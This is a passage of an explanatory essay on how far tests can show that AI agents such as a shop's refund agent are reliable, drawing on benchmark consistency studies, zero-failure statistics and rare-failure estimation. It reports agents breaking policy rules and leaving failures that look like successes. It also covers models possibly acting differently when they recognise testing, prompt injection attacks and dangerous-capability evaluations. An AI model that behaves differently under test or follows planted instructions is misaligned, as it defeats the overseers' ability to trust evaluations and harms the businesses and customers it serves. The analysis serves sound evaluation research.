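Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. On τ-bench's airline tasks, accuracy rose more than consistency between two successive OpenAI models. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for the older model, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer one. A consistency of 0.829 is about what an agent would get if it ran each of the 26 tasks five times, with one run ending differently from the other four on seven tasks and all five runs agreeing on the other nineteen.

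Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. The agent ranked first in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* was right 34.7% of the time, and it ranked above agents with accuracies over 70%.

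Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble than broken tools. The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Eight of the 15 agents had a perfect score when tools failed, but scores for paraphrased instructions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models coped well with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. This is probably because an airline request leads to only a few sensible tool calls however a customer words it, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a different web search. The shop's refund agent is more like the airline agents, so rewording would probably affect it less.

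An agent can score well on paraphrases and still respond inconsistently when a request is reworded, because the score compares averages. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on the airline tasks, but an agent would get the same score if rewording turned three successes into failures and three failures into successes.

Other measures improved more clearly. Each agent rated its confidence after every task, and newer models were better calibrated, so their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On the airline tasks, the average gap shrank from about 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 11 for GPT-5.5. Calibration is useful for planning, but to decide which refunds a person should check, the shop needs the agent to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong. The team measured this by comparing successful runs with failed ones and counting how often the successful run had the higher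 confidence. Guessing would give 50%, while GPT-5.2 scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 72%. On GAIA, this measure did not improve noticeably across model generations, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

Newer models also generally broke fewer rules, but the improvement was not uniform. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of cases, slightly more than GPT-5.2, and its violations had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Most violations in the study were of low or moderate severity. For the airline tasks, the rules covered identity checks, unauthorised changes, correct amounts of money and customers' attempts to talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

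The findings come from only two benchmarks, and the airline results rest on 26 tasks, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, and another scaffold might have produced a different pattern. GPT-4o judged violations by reading transcripts and may have misjudged some. The Princeton team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through an input file and through websites that hosted copies, but it closed these routes before producing the final results. The tests set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings companies use.

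### Similar averages, different agents

Five runs per task give only a coarse picture of consistency. Li and colleagues at Microsoft and several universities ran 507 business tasks 20 times each in a simulated environment called ThinkingBox. The tasks, which included refunds, booking changes and requests for software access, came from online retail, hotels, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. For every run, ThinkingBox gave the agent a fresh copy of the database and a simulated user who revealed some facts only when asked. It then compared the final database with the correct one. The agent could take any route to the right result, but a missing, wrong or extra change counted as a failure. For 30 tasks, ThinkingBox also checked the agent's final message.

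The table shows how often five of the models succeeded, and how many of the 507 tasks they passed every time, only sometimes or never.

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Passed no runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
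| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate, but Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks on every run. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. Kimi-K3 found a correct solution at least once on 476 tasks, more than any other model, but passed only 68 of them on every run. A company that compared these models only on average success would miss this difference.

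The table also shows why a single success rate is a poor model of an agent. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of the 507 tasks, which means probably none, but it did so on 241. Its success depended heavily on the task, and the outcome was uncertain only for the 160 tasks in the middle column. For Kimi-K3, that column contains four-fifths of the benchmark.

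Retrying until the agent succeeds would require somebody to recognise the failures, and most of them looked like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one tool call that changes data and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the agent had done both and the last tool response contained no explicit error. The agent made an unintended extra change in 43% of the failures. ThinkingBox could discard the database after each failed run, but a shop has only one database, so a second attempt would start from whatever the first one left behind.

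Some of the inconsistency came from outside the agents. The simulated user was a language model with some randomness, so its wording varied between the 20 runs of a task. Li and colleagues also counted technical faults, such as failed connections to the model's server, as failures. But the simulated user was always cooperative and never changed its mind or misremembered an order number, so real customers could well cause more variation. The tasks are synthetic reconstructions of private business cases, and Li and colleagues do not present them as a representative sample of office work.

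Other experiments with recent models also show that testers can learn little about a particular task from a single run. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran their 100 programming tasks five times per model. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra got full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 for only nine. Which model is better depends on whether a programmer will check the result and ask for another attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent on individual tasks even though its overall score was stable. Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for current models, so these figures would be too pessimistic for routine work.

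A stable overall score can hide this kind of variation because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were run repeatedly, results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. The average score across all tasks was almost the same as the one originally recorded, but agents tended to do worse on tasks they had originally passed and better on those they had failed. A shop that runs each test once and then trusts its agent with the kinds of request it passed will therefore tend to overestimate how well the agent handles them.

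*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many combinations of model and supporting software on four tasks. Counting each combination on each task separately, 42% finished in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another.

### Will better models be consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be measured separately because agents with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter. When an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find those tasks and either fix the problem or pass the tasks to a person. They can't do this if the failures change from run to run. The researchers accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, so it wouldn't need a separate measure. But they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

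However, the objection has more force than this reply suggests, because greater capability helps agents be consistent well before they are perfect. An agent with an average success rate of $a$ must have an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum rises from 0.04 at 60% accuracy to 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

At the accuracies measured so far, though, consistency can still vary considerably independently of accuracy. In the ThinkingBox results, the two rose together in one comparison and moved in opposite directions in another. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, average success rose from 32% to 66.5%, and the number of tasks passed on all 20 runs rose from 70 to 241, which is consistent with the objection. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, average success fell from 65% to 58%, yet the number of tasks passed every time rose from 128 to 231. Astra also failed every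 time on 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. So a newer model can be much more consistent without being more accurate, which supports treating the two as separate properties. This also counts against the pessimistic reading of the Princeton study, that consistency has hardly improved and may not improve in future.

Consistent failure is less useful to a shop than to researchers running a benchmark. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, so they can list the 147 tasks that Astra failed every time. The shop can make such a list only for the messages in its tests, not for what the next customer will write.

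Small failure rates also add up when an agent handles many requests. Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000 requests a week and, unlike any agent in these studies, has a 99.9% chance of handling each one correctly. If errors are independent, about 37% of weeks would be free of mistakes. With a 99% chance per request, only about one week in 23,000 would be.

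## How much can a clean test record prove?

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 1,000 refund requests and the agent handles all of them correctly. An agent that mishandles one request in 5,000 would pass this test about 82% of the time, yet it would mishandle an average of about two of the 10,000 requests that arrive every day. A clean record can only rule out failure rates above a certain level, and a short formula gives that level.

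### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails. Assume that $p$ is the same for every run and that no run's outcome affects another's. The probability that $n$ runs are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. Next, choose a small probability $\alpha$, such as 5%, below which a clean record would be too lucky to believe. Solving $(1-p)^n=\alpha$ gives the highest failure rate that the record has not ruled out:

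$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n}$$

The confidence level is $1-\alpha$. At 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Daily failures at that limit, with 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,507 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
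| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

After 1,000 clean runs, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of requests fail, which could still mean up to about 30 failures a day. To claim a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million clean runs. That is as many requests as it receives in 300 days, and at ten cents each, the runs would cost $300,000.

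The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.3% or higher, the agent would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record.

The shop may care more about what will happen next than about a limit on $p$. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered that question for an observer who starts with essentially no opinion about the failure rate. After a failure-free period $t_0$, this observer should give a further failure-free period $t$ a probability of

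$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The same formula works if we count requests instead of hours. After 1,000 clean requests, the odds are even that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The agent has a one in eleven chance of getting through its first day of 10,000 requests without a failure.

A small number of repeats proves very little about any single task. In the ThinkingBox experiments, Claude Opus 5 passed 241 business tasks on all 20 runs, but 20 clean runs of one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A tester can't pool the results into 4,820 clean runs, because the tester would have picked those tasks for having no failures.

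A similar problem arises when a test finds a failure. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the 95% limit to about 0.47%, but most developers would rather change the agent's instructions and test again. The changed agent is a new system, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a clean round will occur by luck. Suppose none of the shop's changes has any effect and the agent keeps failing on 0.3% of requests. Each round of 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of being clean, so after 14 rounds the shop is more likely than not to have seen a clean one. If it reports only that round, its claim of 95% confidence is invalid.

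### Which runs count

The bound applies whether or not the agent is deterministic. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. A conventional program is always right or always wrong on a given input, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its failures seem random. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and the inputs it receives. An agent that samples its words adds a second source of chance, and the bound covers both.

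The formula requires the test requests to be a random sample of those customers will send. The bound does not apply to other kinds of request. The runs must also be independent. A deterministic agent that answers the same message correctly 1,000 times provides only one piece of evidence about customers' messages. If the shop writes 50 messages and runs each 20 times, the record is equivalent to somewhere between 50 and 1,000 independent runs. In the worst case, where each message always produces the same result, the upper limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions may correlate them, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

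With a fixed budget, the shop has to choose between testing more messages and testing each one more times. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small chat model, 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts that produced no unsafe responses in the first five runs, 16% produced at least one in the longer test.

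Five runs per prompt were therefore plenty to estimate the average, but far too few to declare particular prompts safe. Testers need not spread the extra runs evenly across prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple classifier on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained about a quarter of the hidden failures.

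Finally, somebody or something has to recognise each failure. In the same experiments, a person checked 200 of the automated judge's labels, and the judge had caught 76% of the responses that the person considered failures. If the shop's judge missed failures at that rate, 1,000 apparently clean runs would support a limit of about 0.39%, not 0.30%. This correction assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of clean runs can put a limit on how often that kind occurs.

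### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced the limits of this arithmetic long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners, and one of $10^{-12}$ failures per hour for a processor that controls urban trains. Targets this strict have a practical basis. At $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

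Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge must see $10^9$ hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have even odds of another $10^9$ hours without failure. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion may accept a shorter test. In their example, the test lasts a thousand hours and the target is a median of a million hours to the next failure. The test adds so little that the observer must essentially believe in the million hours before it begins.

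Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for one failure in a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would be 1.3 years.

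Agents have some of this advantage. The shop's agent receives about seven requests a minute, and the shop can run many copies in parallel against simulated databases, so the time testing takes is less of an obstacle than it was for flight control. The cost of the runs and the supply of realistic requests matter more. Butler and Finelli add that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

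Neither gradual debugging nor redundancy solves the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers tend to find and fix the faults that often cause failures first, which leaves many that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

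Butler and Finelli showed that experiments cannot confirm that redundant versions of a program fail independently when failures are very rare. If three versions vote and each fails once in a million inputs, two should fail together only about three times in a trillion, but only if their failures are independent. Suppose instead that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. The shop would have the same problem if it used three refund agents that vote, even if it bought them from different companies.

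Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good development process, formal proofs or a history of successful products could make up for what testing cannot show. They judged that each helps a little. For example, if a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. They concluded that nobody yet had a way to demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: accept a more modest target, or stop trying to establish the failure rate by experiment.

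### One answer or ten thousand

Failures that short tests miss are common in language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small chat models the same 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They worded the requests plainly and used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first took one greedy answer per request, then sampled 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and had another model judge which were harmful.

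| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, not how often they did so. Even a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer would have a 63% chance of being counted. Part of the gap between the columns also comes from the change in temperature, since greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. False alarms could also raise the figure, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for most requests. They are unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because the same judge found far fewer harmful answers from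 Olmo-3-7B.

The figures show that safety training can make a behaviour rare without removing it, and that testing one answer per request cannot distinguish a rare behaviour from an absent one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. The figures do not indicate how often an agent would issue a wrong refund, because these models only answered single messages and had no tools.

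### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Angell and colleagues also present a way to estimate such small probabilities without drawing 10,000 samples each time. They use a form of importance sampling, an old statistical method in which the tester samples from an altered system that fails more often and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

Suppose the shop's agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of denying a particular request without checking the database. In 500 ordinary runs, the shop would have only about a 5% chance of seeing this even once. The shop then alters a copy of the model so that the chance rises to one in ten. In 500 runs, the copy will fail about 50 times. Each failure was a thousand times more likely in the copy than in the original, so the shop counts it as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000, which matches the original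 agent's failure rate.

For whole answers, the formula is

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c)$$

Here $c$ is the request and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are answers from the altered model. The judge's verdict $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the answer's probability under the original model, $p$, divided by its probability under the altered model, $q$. Both are products of the token probabilities that the models compute anyway.

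To make the altered copy, Angell and colleagues collected examples of safe and unsafe text, calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two, and added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. To limit how much the altered model differed from the original, they also blended the two or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

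To use this method, the shop would need the model's weights, which a company that rents its model does not have. It would also need a reliable judge and a definition of the failure in advance, so the method could not discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never reproduces one of those ways, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

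Later methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the model until the event becomes frequent, without needing any examples of it beforehand. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to check, which looked for particular tokens in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation used for training. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate, the error stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated estimates, averaged over the rarest events. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026)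 instead use a technique from statistical physics that repeatedly edits a text and keeps or rejects each edit. They demonstrated it on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with two versions of a model, from before and after some safety training. The difference between their token probabilities shows what the training changed. ALE reverses that change and keeps going past the earlier version until the failure is common. It then measures how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate is rising at that point and extends a straight line back to the safety-trained model to estimate its failure rate.

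In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs of either version of the model typically show no failures, so direct testing at that scale cannot reveal whether the training helped. ALE, which estimates failure rates, needs about 1,000 judged runs and roughly 2,000 that need no judging. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates down to about one in 100,000.

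The exceptions show the danger of using an altered model that fails differently from the original. On one programming task, the amplified model never wrote the faulty programs that the trained model occasionally wrote, so importance sampling put the failure rate about 77 times too low. ALE's straight-line estimate was only 31% too high on that task, but it was eight times too low on another.

None of these experiments involved an agent using tools over many steps. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending importance sampling to conversations with a simulated user, but they did not test it. Long runs are difficult because the correction multiplies one ratio for every token, so small differences between the two models can build up until a few runs determine most of the estimate.

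### Forecasting the worst request

The methods above estimate how often a model fails on one fixed request. The shop will also receive requests it never tested, and some may be much riskier than any in its tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example. If one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred.

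*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, proposes extrapolating from the riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the shop has 1,000 test messages and estimates, for each, the probability that the agent pays an undeserved refund. It converts these probabilities to a suitable scale and ranks them. About one message in 1,000 should be as risky as the highest-ranked, and about one in 100 as risky as the tenth. If $S(\tau)$ is the fraction of messages with a risk score above $\tau$, the method assumes that for the highest scores

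$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

The shop fits this line to its ten or so highest scores and extends it to estimate how risky the worst message in a million will be. It can do this even if the agent never failed in the test, because a message can make failure more likely without causing a failure.

Estimating the risk of each message takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful reply as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues replaced that stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. They had a model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 requests, used 30% of the paraphrases as a test set, and predicted the highest risks among the rest quite accurately. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so most of those in the larger set closely resembled some in the test set, which would not be true of messages from real customers.

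Risk can also vary widely between paraphrases of the same request. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the riskiest of the question's 25 paraphrases. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to other wordings.

The forecast can fail if the highest scores don't follow a straight line, or if the test lacks a kind of request that turns up in use. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. They argue that a better forecasting formula can't fix this in general, because a model's behaviour on common requests may carry too little information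 to predict its behaviour on rare ones.

Their alternative is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and penalised the model for the difference between the forecast and the result. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on new tasks. For a conventional reinforcement-learning agent in a simple grid world with rare traps, it cut the error 14-fold. The method is promising, but the developer still needs enough examples of the rare requests to include them in training.

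### When attempts build on one another

So far, each request has been a separate trial, but the calculation changes when an agent makes many attempts at a single goal that takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for tests of whether an agent has dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. In these tests, success is the harmful outcome, so a clean record means that the agent never succeeded.

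Agents rarely complete such a task from start to finish, so evaluators divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models each tried four milestones of one task, ten times per milestone, and failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make after deployment before they could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task at least once was 1% or less.

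The calculation starts from the zero-failure formula, with success and failure swapped. If each milestone has the same probability of success $p$, the chance of forty failures in a row is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5% gives $p \approx 8.8\%$, the highest value consistent with the record at that threshold. The next step depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of $p^4$, or about 0.006%. Such a streak can start in $B-3$ places in a series of $B$ attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most $(B-3)\,p^4$. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A more exact, computer-assisted calculation gives 185.) If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. The chance of that could exceed 1% at the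 eleventh attempt, so the same clean record supports only ten. After 100 attempts, the highest risk compatible with the record would be about 0.6% if failures erase progress and 98% if they do not.

The gap widens with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a permitted risk of 0.01%, the evaluators would need about 1,200 clean results if each failure resets the task, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

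These figures assume that an agent in use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared starting position, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption. It would be false if the agent learned from its failures, or if a shared cause made several milestones easier at once. Suppose that on 1% of occasions an agent has access to a tool that makes both steps of a two-step task easy, and otherwise it fails at both. Each step taken alone succeeds 1% of the time, which suggests a one in 10,000 chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is one in 100.

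Outside tests of dangerous capabilities, a persistent fraudster could exploit an ordinary refund agent in a comparable way. If the agent stores notes between conversations, accepting a false claim on Monday might make the fraud easier on Tuesday. The shop would then have to treat attempts as cumulative, and 1,000 clean tests of single conversations would prove less than they seem to.

### Is a statistical bound enough?

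Defenders of agents can argue, with considerable justification, that engineers have always relied on statistical evidence and that demanding more from agents is a double standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

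Some decisions also require only a modest bound. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to make mistakes and a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. If the shop's staff get 1% of refunds wrong, 299 clean runs on randomly sampled requests are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent does better.

Engineers in other fields can rely on more than statistics. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mechanical engineer can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet in service. A beam that carries ten tonnes will carry five, so one severe test covers many milder conditions. Software has no general equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from exceeding a measurable load. The same is true of agents, which may handle a very difficult refund request correctly and still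 mishandle an easier one.

Engineers also had no statistical bound for the most critical software. The airliner requirement of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour did not cover software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption was unreasonable. The precedent therefore gives less support for using agents in critical roles than the reply implies.

A bound is enough when the shop can tolerate individual failures and mainly needs to limit their number. If ordinary code caps every refund at the $40 purchase price, 30 wrong refunds a day would cost at most $1,200, which the shop can weigh against the savings on staff. The shop would have to renew the bound whenever it changed the model or its instructions, but it could afford a few thousand test runs each time.

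A low average failure rate is little help if the agent can delete the customer database and the shop has no backup, because even one deletion is unacceptable. To be 95% confident of at least a 95% chance of getting through a year without a deletion, the shop would need about 213 million clean runs, or 58 years' worth of requests. The shop would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete the database.

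## Why can behaviour in use differ from behaviour under test?

A clean test record puts an upper limit on an agent's likely failure rate only for requests like those in the test. The shop might test its agent in September on messages from its archive and start using it in October. By Christmas, people who have never shopped there may be writing about gifts, the model's provider may have released a new version, and a fraudster may be experimenting with the wording of claims. The model may also have behaved differently in September because it recognised that it was being tested. If so, the shop could not rely on the September record to predict how often the agent fails.

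### New customers, new software and planted instructions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in a test and the data a system receives in use. In its mildest form, only the mix of requests changes. For example, an agent might fail on 0.1% of routine messages and 4% of disputes. If 95% of the test messages are routine and 5% are disputes, its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. If disputes rise to 20% of messages after Christmas, the rate climbs to almost 0.9%, even though the agent handles each kind of message as before. A shop that recorded its test results by message type could calculate the rate for a new mix in advance, but not if the mix included a type missing from the test, such as a complaint from someone who received the vase as a gift and has no order number.

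The agent itself can change after the shop has approved it. The shop may rewrite its refund policy or add a tool, and a company that rents a model may have to accept the provider's new version. This happened during *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a study of agents with vague instructions. The provider stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4 before the last round of experiments, so that round used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 13.3% of its runs, Sonnet 4 had left behind a file that contradicted the records it was working from. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. The last round also used a different instruction, which may explain part of the increase, but the other nine models in the study behaved almost the same under both instructions.

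Outsiders can also plant instructions in what an agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a web page or an email. This undermines the statistical bound because attackers don't choose their messages at random. If one wording in ten million makes the agent pay a false claim, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who discovers it can send it every day.

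Testers can try known attacks, but resisting those is weak evidence that an agent will resist a new one. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that Claude's tool for reading web pages opens only addresses that the user typed or that a companion search tool returned, so that hostile text can't easily make the model send private data to an attacker's site. Willison had been impressed by this design, but in July 2026 he reported that another researcher had found a flaw in it.

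### What past behaviour determines

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an observer could predict an agent's choices in a changed environment if the observer had unlimited test data, so that chance played no part in the results. The paper's assumptions favour the observer. The observer can see the payoffs, and the agent always makes the decision with the highest expected payoff according to its internal model of what causes what. The agent is also "grounded", which means that its model gives the correct probability of every outcome of every decision in the original environment.

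The paper's example is a medical agent that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of those patients, and B works for half of them. The agent then treats a new group of patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

The observations don't settle this, because they don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure had changed. Treatment A might work for none or all of them, so its success rate in the new group could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. For B, the range is 20% to 80%. One agent could believe that A would work for 80% of the new group and B for 20%, and choose A, while another could believe that A would work for 40% and B for 80%, and choose B. Both agents would be right about everything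 observed, and no test in the original environment could distinguish between them.

The observer can rule out treatment B only if the lowest possible success rate for A is above the highest possible rate for B. For a yes-or-no outcome, and with no other information about the patient, the first theorem of Bellot and colleagues reduces to

$$P_A(z, \text{success}) + P_B(z, \text{failure}) > 1$$

Here $z$ is the new condition, healthy blood pressure. The first term is the probability, in the original environment, that a patient on treatment A has healthy blood pressure and gets better. The second is the probability that a patient on B has healthy blood pressure and does not get better. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out B. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and each treatment worked as well for them as it does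 in the example, the sum would exceed 1 and the observer could be certain the agent would choose A.

Behaviour under test therefore carries over to some changed environments, provided the new condition was already common in the old one. More runs in the same environment would not tighten the bounds, because the calculation already assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds become tighter when the agent is also grounded in environments where experimenters have varied some of the relevant conditions.

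At the other extreme, if the agent knows only that something will change and not how, the observer can't exclude any decision. Knowing what the new inputs look like may narrow the possibilities, but not always enough to exclude a decision. In a variant of the medical example, the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rises from 40% to 90% because the new patients are older, and the observer still can't use the theorem for this case to exclude either treatment.

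Bounds can still be derived under weaker assumptions, but they are wider. In the original example, the agent could believe that A is up to 40 percentage points worse than B. If the agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong, this rises to 55 points in Bellot and colleagues' illustration. It rises to 64 points if the agent pursues its own idea of health, which matches the doctors' in at least 90% of the cases the doctors count as successes. If nobody knows how the two ideas are related, the figure is 100 points, and the observations give no information about what the agent will choose.

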